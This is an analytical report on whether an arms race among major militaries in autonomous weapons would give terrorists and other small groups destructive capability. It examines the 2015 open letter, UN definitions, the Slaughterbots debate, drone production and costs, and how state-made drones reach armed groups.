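# Arms races in autonomous weapons and whether they help small groups acquire destructive capability

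## The claim that an arms race will arm small groups

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that countries have had narrow versions since at least the 1980s, in air and missile defences with an automatic mode for threats that come in too fast for a person to respond. The newer worry is about small, mobile weapons that search for their targets, and about who will end up owning them. In July 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argued in an open letter that if the major military powers raced to build such weapons, terrorists and warlords would eventually get hold of them.

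The researchers released the letter on 28 July at an international AI conference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, collected the signatures. An early count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) gave 20,171, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics. The letter is four paragraphs long and discusses small groups in only a few sentences. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". It argues that every significant military power could mass-produce these weapons cheaply because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare raw materials. It would then be a matter of time before they appeared on the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could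 buy them. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The Kalashnikov is simple enough for almost anyone to use, but that does not fully explain why it turns up in so many civil wars. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, asked in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, a comment on the letter, why fighters in small wars carry the Kalashnikov and not the American M16. He attributed this to supply, because the Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after it collapsed the rifles surfaced in failed states and dictatorships. If he is right, the letter's comparison combines two claims, that mass production makes a weapon cheap and that some state then gives it away or loses it.

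Simpson also distinguished low-end from high-end systems. Low-end systems are small, cheap weapons, similar to civilian drones, that a person might build in a basement. High-end systems are costly aircraft, ships and vehicles that need industries and test programmes outsiders can see. An arms race in high-end systems, such as robot warships, may therefore do nothing to arm small groups.

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up weapons quickly in response to one another. *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, which one of the letter's drafters published in Defense One a month later, describes the mechanism. Each rival pushes the technology forward for fear of losing its edge, and the low cost of entry helps the technology spread. On this account, small groups get the older and cruder weapons, which become easier to obtain as the leaders move on to better ones.

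### Which weapons count

Governments spent years disagreeing about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a reply to the letter, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a UN meeting at which some participants thought that existing weapons already qualified, while the United Kingdom held that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist (CNAS 2015). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading advocate of the letter's argument, later told the UK Parliament that Britain defined the term much more strictly than the rest of the world. Under a definition that strict, the question of whether small groups could acquire autonomous weapons would not arise, because nobody can build them.

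Governments have since moved closer to agreement. They discuss the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin by observers of the talks, lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that session. Adding the word can only narrow the definition, because a weapon must then do all three things. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026,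 according to a UN transcript. In November the treaty's member states extended the talks by two years but did not open negotiations on binding rules, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Campaigners use nearly the same definition. Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

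In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair makes two clarifications that help with hard cases. The first is that the deciding factor is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The second distinguishes between a particular formation chosen by the people planning an attack and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

Once laid, a landmine attacks without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, which comes close to describing a mine. But a simple mine is a borderline case, because it does not identify or choose between targets, and governments already regulate mines under a separate part of the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons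 (CCW). Mines are also an unhelpful case for the question of small groups, because someone has to carry each one to the place where the victim will come.

The definition excludes a homing missile when a person picks the ship or aircraft and the missile only follows it. The 2015 letter excluded cruise missiles on similar grounds. But the definition covers the same missile if the user can also send it towards an area to strike whatever it finds there of a certain class. Under the chair's capability test, the missile seems to count even if nobody uses it that way.

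Some drones guide themselves only at the end of the flight. A pilot flies the drone and chooses the target, and software holds it on course for the last stretch. Because a person chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon, but it shares one of the properties that worry people about such weapons, which is resistance to jamming. Jamming blocks the radio or satellite signals that a remotely controlled drone needs. A drone that can fly the last stretch without the signal is less vulnerable to jamming, though it still needs a pilot.

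In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) says that ordinary civilian drones could already lock onto a particular person by 2022. A camera drone that follows its owner down a ski slope doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it carries no weapon and the owner chose whom it would follow. Russell worries that it would take little to turn such a drone into one that does. He thinks that once somebody adapts the software for killing, there will be no practical way to stop copies from spreading.

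### Which groups count

A small group here means a lone attacker, cell, gang or cult with no territory and no state budget. Many writers use "non-state actor" instead, a much wider term that covers very different users. For example, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, as Anews reported, and the ICRC has warned of misuse by armed groups and for criminal or terrorist purposes.

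A lone attacker clearly counts as a small group, since he has only one person's money, skills and free time and operates in a country with a working police force. A cartel is harder to classify because it has cash, can hire specialists and may have survived years of police pressure. It is a rich gang where it smuggles and extorts, but looks more like an armed movement where it controls whole towns. The Houthis are not a small group. They seized Yemen's capital in 2014 and went on to govern much of the country's north, with tax revenue and with weapons and training from Iran.

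A finding about the Houthis may not hold for a cell in a European city. A movement with territory can test weapons in the open, lose many of them and try again, and its sponsor can send finished weapons along with people who know how to use them. A cell has to do everything unnoticed and may have to succeed on the first attempt. A movement's failures are a somewhat better guide to what a cell can do than its successes, since anything that a movement with territory and a sponsor has tried and failed to do is probably beyond a cell as well. This inference can still be wrong, because armed movements often attack defended ships and bases, while a cell can choose a place or crowd with little or no protection.

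### Why the missing operator matters

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) called a system scalable if its owner can increase its impact just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable, because a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if there are a million soldiers to use them and something like a whole nation-state to support them. He argued that it would take only a few people to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

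Like rifles, remotely piloted drones need about one operator each. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that roughly 10,000 drones were operating on the front lines in Ukraine, and that they needed about 10,000 people to fly them. With autonomy, one person could launch a swarm of 100. Software costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every new pilot needs training. Scharre disagrees with Russell about a good deal, but he too thinks that these economics favour smaller actors in relative terms.

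Autonomy can let a small group use more drones at once, but only up to the number it owns. With remote piloting, each person can fly about one drone at a time, so a cell of five people with twenty drones can fly five. If autonomy let each person manage 100, the five could in principle manage 500 between them, but the cell could still launch only its twenty.

Russell accepts this, writing in a 2022 article that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would not pose a very different threat from small numbers of piloted ones. He made a partial exception for assassination, because an autonomous weapon has no radio link to jam or trace. His main fear is of very large numbers, and he told Breaking Defense (2019) that the barrier to those is mass production. The arms race matters to the argument because armies are the customers most likely to pay for mass production.

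### The argument in five premises

Written out, the claim of 2015 needs all of the following:

1. Major militaries are racing to build autonomous weapons.
2. The race makes such weapons cheap and plentiful.
3. The weapons, or the skills to make them, reach small groups that would otherwise lack them.
4. Those groups could then do serious harm.
5. Defences will not cancel the gain.

The signatories treated an arms race as close to certain once one power pushed ahead, and they stated without qualification that the weapons would be cheap and would spread. To support the claim of harm, they listed possible uses, including assassination and the killing of a particular ethnic group. They did not discuss defences.

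Premise 3 covers two routes by which a group can acquire a weapon. On the ready-made route, the group obtains a finished weapon that a manufacturer built for a state, by sale, gift, capture or theft, which is how Kalashnikov rifles spread. On the self-made route, the group assembles its own weapon from civilian goods, software and skills. The words "would otherwise lack them" matter most on the self-made route. If civilian firms would have sold the same parts and programs without any military demand, the premise is false even though the group has its weapon, because the arms race did not supply it.

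Premises 4 and 5 together concern destructive capability, which is a group's ability to cause serious harm in practice, given its own limits and the defences it faces. A defence, or countermeasure, is anything that detects, stops or weakens an attack, from a sophisticated jammer to a simple net. All five premises are matters of degree. If a race made weapons only somewhat cheaper, or if defences cancelled most of the gain, the race would still add to small groups' destructive capability, but by less.

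### *Slaughterbots* and the reply to it

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that dramatises the argument. A company executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill, and boasts that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. Delegates to the UN talks in Geneva could see the film that month.

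Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, responded in December, by which time the film had more than two million views. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it science fiction, though he granted that it worked very well as propaganda. He named four assumptions behind the film and judged them questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints them. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied the next month. The exchange covers all five premises.

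Scharre first disputed the idea that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. This idea falls under premises 1 and 2. In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2018) replied that small lethal drones such as the American Switchblade were already in mass production, although the Switchblade still needed a radio link. They also cited a 2016 test in which the US Air Force released 103 small unarmed drones from three fighter jets. They expected an arms race to push manufacturers to make such weapons smaller and much cheaper, and to produce more of them.

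On premise 3, Scharre argued that governments can keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread for anyone to stop. Russell and colleagues replied that mass-produced autonomous micro-drones would probably cost less than a Kalashnikov, and that ISIS, with an estimated budget of 2 billion dollars in 2015, could probably have paid for millions of them if a black market had offered them. ISIS governed cities in Iraq and Syria that year, so in the terms used above it was an armed movement with territory, not a small group.

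Scharre also questioned premise 4, doubting that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. The four authors replied that a state can attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but a non-state group can reach such a scale only with autonomous weapons, because one operator could then deploy thousands of them. An arms race would therefore shift power from states, which treaties and trade partly restrain, to groups without such ties.

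The sharpest exchange was over premise 5. Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few governments have had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective, less than when the bombing began nine months earlier.

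Scharre (2018) then narrowed the disagreement in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that coordinate among themselves. He had two recent attacks in mind, one with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. He thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserves the name "weapons of mass destruction". Premise 4 requires only serious harm, so someone with Scharre's expectations could accept it and still reject the film. Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what is technically feasible, and that their differences had as much to do with politics and how institutions react as with engineering.

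### Total risk and the effect of racing

The effect of an arms race on the danger from small groups is the difference between the risk with a race and the risk without one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a small group killing hundreds of people with autonomous weapons in the next ten years is 10 per cent if the major powers race and 9 per cent if they do not. The total risk is alarming, but the race accounts for one percentage point of it. If the figures were 3 per cent and 1 per cent, the total would be much lower, but racing would have tripled it. A government weighing the benefits of restraint against its drawbacks needs to know how much risk racing adds, while police planning to protect a stadium need to know the total.

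If Scharre is right that the makings of a crude autonomous weapon are already everywhere, the total risk from small groups is higher, but an arms race can add less to it. If Russell is right that mass production is the main barrier, racing could have a large effect, because military orders would remove that barrier. Racing might even reduce the risk. Scharre told Breaking Defense that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures, and armies in a race would presumably buy defences as well as weapons. If those defences later became cheap enough for airports and concert halls, a world that had raced could be safer from small groups than one that had not.

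A world without an arms race would still contain autonomous weapons. Armies had automatic missile defences long before the letter, and they would go on buying some systems for reasons other than rivalry. Civilian firms would still sell drones and publish software. The effect of racing includes only the weapons, price cuts and skills that would not have existed without the rivalry, and nobody can directly observe a world without the race.

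## Whether armies are racing, and which weapons the race makes cheap

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for telling an arms race from routine military modernisation. Two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they must do so in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal. In a race he expected more than 10 per cent, and sometimes as much as 20 or 25.

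Scharre applied this test to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no race. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, which makes it hard to count.

Small drones are easier to count because armies order them in batches and often publish the numbers. Wallace's test also measures a country's whole military budget, but a country can race in one class of weapon while its total spending barely changes. The output of small weapons matters more than total spending for the danger from small groups.

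### The United States and China

The Pentagon requested more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal year 2027, three times the 2026 level, Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*. Its request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that oversees its drones and other unmanned systems, was $53.6 billion, more than 200 times the $225.9 million the office received in 2026. The threefold increase is a fairer measure of whether the United States is racing because, as Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* explains, the office's request brings all the department's unmanned programmes under one heading for the first time, and the office would have up to five years to spend the money.

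Much of the $53.6 billion would not buy weapons. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for countering them, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the total, is for "collaborative autonomy" (machines that work together).

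Congress has not approved the $53.6 billion. The administration had put it in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate committee's own bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work, though he still hoped to secure the full defence budget by other means.

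Whether the United States passes Wallace's test could depend on what Congress approves. Edwards's figures imply that the Pentagon spent about $25 billion on drones and counter-drone systems in 2026. If the $53.6 billion is part of the $74 billion, as seems likely, the rest of the request is about $20 billion, and the Senate's $6.2 billion would bring the total to roughly $27 billion. By this rough estimate, spending would grow by about 8 per cent in 2027 instead of tripling. If Congress passed only the ordinary part of the request, the whole defence budget would grow by about 4 per cent instead of 42.

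The Pentagon's actual orders are smaller still. Its main programme for cheap attack drones, Drone Dominance, has $1 billion to buy about 340,000 of them over two years (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). By late August 2026 manufacturers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered in the first round (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The Pentagon planned to order another 60,000 after the second round (Executive Gov, *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*). In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in the years after.

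China's announced defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is between the rates Wallace treats as normal and as racing, but the total budget does not show how much China spends on autonomous weapons. China's role is clearer in the supply of parts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

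### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are producing drones on a larger scale. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Sceptics had doubted his first promise of one million. Most are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expected Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million of these in 2026 (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). One Ukrainian manufacturer, Grim Tech, claims to deliver as many as 350,000 drones a month (TechRadar, *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*), which is more than the whole American programme plans to buy in two years.

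Output is also rising fast. Ukraine's defence procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries were about 3.7 times as high, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). These figures cover one agency, so some of the growth may come from purchases that shifted between buyers. Roblin estimates that Russia also makes many millions of FPV drones a year. Kempkey and colleagues report that North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory zone to help make the larger Shahed-type drones.

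Each side is building up quickly in response to the other, as the definition of an arms race requires. However, they are also at war, while Scharre's examples of classic arms races, between the British and German navies before 1914 and between the nuclear superpowers, involved rivals who were not fighting each other. Two armies at war would want millions of drones even if every other power held back, so much of this production would probably happen without a race among the major powers.

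### The case that this is ordinary modernisation

Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they are much less sure that the result is a real arms race. Rivals may just be modernising in parallel, and they acknowledge that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons, which fits badly with the idea of a competition between armies.

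The American case gives this view some support. Officials and analysts often explain the new spending by pointing to what worked in recent wars, such as the drone attacks that Ukraine and Israel launched from behind enemy lines. An army that copies a successful weapon is modernising, whoever its rival is. But some of the countries that have used cheap drones well are American adversaries. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Lopez reports that the Pentagon presented Drone Dominance as its answer to the drone challenge from other nations. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race". These statements are only modest evidence of a race, since naming a rival helps to get money from Congress.

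Much of the 2015 argument also still holds if the competition is what Scharre prefers to call it, a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Scharre thinks this could produce an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster. A security dilemma would support premise 2 as strongly as an arms race would, if it led governments to place equally large orders.

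Premise 1 seems true of Russia and Ukraine. The United States and China are also building up, partly in reaction to each other, but American spending has so far lagged far behind American announcements.

### How much autonomy is in use

Most of the drones that armies are buying don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although Oliverio describes the American plan as a stockpile of millions of autonomous weapons. Neros, a Californian company, won an order for 14,000 drones in the second American round. The company says its Archer AI can fly itself to an "operator-selected target" when communications fail, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), so a person still chooses what it hits. Ukraine's Avengers system helps people find targets by scanning drone footage. It flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week but doesn't attack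 them.

Russia's Lancet attack drone is harder to classify. Kempkey and colleagues, citing a December 2023 report, describe a computing module that recognises targets in the last phase of the drone's flight. The module might keep the drone on a target that a person has already picked, or it might let the drone pick one, and the hardware alone does not show which.

In a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, towards a particular petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone that chose its own target, according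 to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition in the UN talks, but people had chosen the place, so the software had only a narrow choice of targets.

Both armies moved toward autonomous weapons gradually. Russia has used the V2U, another attack drone with onboard AI, in combat since February 2025 and began test flights of the AI-guided Molniya in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine also tested a fully autonomous system in 2026 against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

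Fully autonomous swarms are further off, and Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet fielded one. According to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*, American programmes aim to let one operator direct several drones at once, but coordinating drones at scale without people remains a technical problem, especially where the enemy disrupts communications. Armies are mass-producing drones and using some autonomous ones, but they have not shown that one person can control thousands, which Russell's argument about scalable weapons also requires.

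### What large orders make cheap

High-end systems are out of reach for small groups, and long-range attack drones are too, to a lesser degree. An analyst speaking to Task & Purpose about Iran's attacks described $100,000 drones destroying radars worth millions. Drones at that price are a bargain for an army but still expensive for a small group. Some of the new American money is going to this class of weapon. Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge* (2026) describes a possible $500 million competition for long-range strike drones.

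Low-end attack drones cost a few thousand dollars or less. The Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 each for the first 30,000 under its Drone Dominance program and $2,300 each by the last round, when it would order 150,000. Part of this saving would come from scale. For example, a production line that cost $10 million to set up would add $1,000 to the price of each drone if it made 10,000 of them, but only about $67 if it made 150,000.

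Manufacturers also learn to waste less material and to assemble and test faster as they build more. Engineers often describe this with an experience curve, on which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Between the first 30,000 drones and the planned total of 340,000, output doubles about three and a half times. If the price fell 20 per cent per doubling, it would drop from $5,000 to about $2,290 (5,000 × 0.8^3.5), almost exactly the Pentagon's target. Aircraft makers have used 20 per cent as a rule of thumb since the 1930s, so the plan is ambitious but plausible.

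The price has not fallen yet. The Pentagon valued the second round at $300 million for 60,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*. That is again $5,000 each, while the experience curve would suggest about $3,500. The comparison is a little unfair because the second round had tougher requirements, including strikes at 15 kilometres and flights at night. The makers had also not finished the first order, so they had had less practice than the plan assumed. An official told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the aim was to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. If the billion dollars buys little more than that, the average price will stay close to $5,000.

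Competition between suppliers should help lower prices. In the June qualifier for the second round, 49 companies entered 79 different drones. The Pentagon gives larger orders to companies that rank higher, and the ranking changes quickly. Skycutter, a British firm flying a Ukrainian design, won the first round by about 12 points but came fourth in the long-range part of the second. The plan also cuts the number of suppliers from 12 to five, which gives each remaining supplier a longer production run but removes some competition.

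Steady orders matter as well as large ones. Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said that predictable contracts let manufacturers organise production and order components in advance (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%*, 2026). If a government orders heavily for one year and then stops, a factory has little reason to invest in machines that take several years to pay for themselves.

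Autonomy is already cheap, largely because civilian robotics created a market for the hardware. The computing module that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone belongs to a range that starts at $249, and its maker sells it to students, developers and start-ups. Military money mostly adds software and the data to train it. Britain, for example, has signed a deal with Ukraine for battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

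### What keeps prices up

Parts are the main obstacle to cheaper American drones. Ukrainian and Russian factories rely on mass-produced Chinese components, which American law bars from the Pentagon's drones. Only three of the 11 companies with first-round contracts had delivered in full by late August. Roblin blames the delays on shortages of compliant motors, batteries, sensors and chips.

So far, the American programme is trying to make a more secure version of drones that other countries already build for less. A small group has no reason to pay extra for a drone without Chinese parts. In the longer run, though, a second large industry making motors and batteries would add to world supply, which could lower prices for everyone.

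Military requirements add costs too. Scharre notes that equipment built to military specifications must survive a wider range of conditions than comparable commercial products, and that armies need new methods for testing AI. Each Drone Dominance competitor had to face counter-drone systems in the second round. A cell planning one attack could accept a failure rate that no army would, although frequent failures would also make the weapon less dangerous.

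A weapon that is cheap to make may still be out of a small group's reach, because secrecy and export controls keep others from buying it at the price an army pays. When a manufacturer cannot share its design, rivals cannot learn from its work and repeat its mistakes. Export controls also limit who can buy the finished weapon. Ukraine makes millions of combat drones a year, but it issued its first export licence for finished ones only on 1 July 2026, for drones going to the US Army.

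Premise 2 looks sound for low-end drones, at least in Ukraine and Russia, where production has reached the millions. It is weaker as a claim about racing between the United States and China, because most American price cuts are still only planned and Chinese civilian industry had already made the components cheap.

### Whether a race also raises demand

A race might also increase the number of people who want such weapons. If a strong power fights mainly with machines and keeps its soldiers far from the front, its weaker opponents can no longer wear it down by killing soldiers, as insurgents have often done to foreign armies. They may instead attack its civilians, whom they can still reach. If this is right, autonomous forces push weaker opponents towards terrorism while mass production makes weapons cheaper for them.

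Armies want drones partly to keep soldiers out of danger, and they may use drones against small groups as well as other armies. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, has announced an autonomous warfare command whose tasks include countering "narcoterrorism".

It is less certain that this leads to terrorism. Cheap drones also give a weak side new ways to hit military targets, as the destroyed radars show, so they may relieve the pressure to attack civilians. A group that does turn to terrorism can use guns, vehicles or ordinary bombs. Criminals' demand for drones also grew without any such push. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count in which cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, years before Southern Command announced its plans.

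The incentive to attack civilians also comes from the gap between strong and weak, not from rivalry among the strong. A single power that built autonomous forces without any competitor would give its weaker opponents the same incentive. An arms race adds to it only if it widens the gap faster. Even then, the victims might not live in the strong power's own cities. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that 98 per cent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries already in conflict.

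## How state-made weapons reach small groups

An arms race among states can arm small groups directly only if some of the weapons leave state control. A country can export a weapon to a buyer who passes it on, a sponsor government can give it to fighters it supports, fighters can capture it in battle, or someone can steal it or bribe a guard to get it. Armed movements have obtained guided weapons in all four ways. Cells and gangs have done so much less often.

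### Export and resale

Far more countries own military drones now than a generation ago. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers between 1995 and September 2023, counting sales, leases, gifts and transfers onward by a recipient. About 40 per cent went to Europe, and 134 went to the Middle East. Africa received roughly two transfers a year up to 2019 and nearly 13 a year after that. A single transfer can involve many drones, so the dataset indicates the number of owners better than the number of weapons.

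The main sellers have changed too. Since 2018 Turkey, China and the United States have together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of those sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. CNAS thinks that American restraint under an export-control agreement encouraged Turkey and China to compete. Each new owner is another possible source of leaked weapons, and the original seller has little control over how well a buyer guards them.

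The best examples of weapons being passed on after export involve shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, or MANPADS (man-portable air defence systems). *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, reports that American and Yemeni forces seized ten Chinese-made missiles from an Iranian boat off Yemen in 2013. Somebody had presumably bought them from China and was sending them on, probably to the Houthis, but the seizure prevented their use.

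Exports can also reach fighters whom neither the seller nor the buyer meant to arm. The War Zone's *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing* describes North Korean missiles held by Hamas and several Syrian armed groups. The Syrian groups appear to have obtained theirs from government stocks. The evidence that drones spread this way is weaker, because in the best-documented transfers to armed groups, a government supplied them deliberately.

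### Supply by a sponsor state

That government is Iran, which CNAS lists as a top supplier of one-way attack drones. Iran has sent them to Russia and Tajikistan, but also to the Houthis, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* notes that experts correctly expected civilian drones to spread quickly among armed groups but were surprised by the spread of Iranian combat drones. It attributes that spread to Iran's fast technical progress and willingness to share.

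State sponsors were already arming insurgents with guided weapons in the 1980s. The United States gave about 900 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan fighters, who used them against Soviet forces between 1986 and 1989, according to RANE's *Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2010).

The Houthis have made the heaviest use of weapons from a state sponsor. In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, Haugstvedt (2024) counted 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. The Houthis carried out 431 of them, including every attack on commercial ships and 88 per cent of those on civilian airports. They used drones together with missiles and small boats against merchant ships, and sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities*. Long War Journal (2026) reported that they were still attacking the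 Yemeni port of Mocha with drones and missiles in August 2026.

UN inspections have not cut off the Houthis' weapons supply. Britain told the UN Security Council that as many as 500 truckloads of material had bypassed UN inspectors and entered Houthi ports since October 2023, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes four channels through which the Houthis get weapons and says that many routes remain unknown.

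The Houthis no longer depend entirely on finished weapons. According to ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024), they began producing drones on a large scale around 2018, using Iranian technology. A drone assembled in Yemen to an Iranian design falls between the ready-made and self-made routes, because the Houthis built it but would probably not have it without a state's engineers and parts.

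Other Iranian-backed groups have killed people with drones on a smaller scale. On 28 January 2024, the Iraqi militia Kataib Hezbollah killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes these as the first recorded American deaths from an enemy drone.

None of these recipients is a small group. A sponsor wants a lasting partner it can influence, and it may face retaliation if someone traces a weapon back to it. A lone attacker or an unknown cell offers little in return for that risk. Denton-Townshend (2025), in *An Assessment on State Sponsorship, Drones and the Expanded Capabilities*, argues that cheap drones make armed groups more useful to states and so more likely to attract sponsors. If so, the extra weapons would still go to movements first. The movements might then pass some to small groups through their own contacts. The UN report on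 the Houthis describes extensive links with Al Shabaab in Somalia, though Al Shabaab is also an armed movement with territory.

### Why Hezbollah flew so few drones

Groups with a state sponsor do not always use drones heavily. In 2020 Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed wrote in War Room, a US Army War College publication, that Hezbollah accounted for only 3 per cent of the incidents in their dataset of drone use by violent non-state groups. By then Hezbollah had owned Iranian military drones for about two decades. In 2004 it became the first such group known to launch a drone successfully, and in 2006 the first to arm one.

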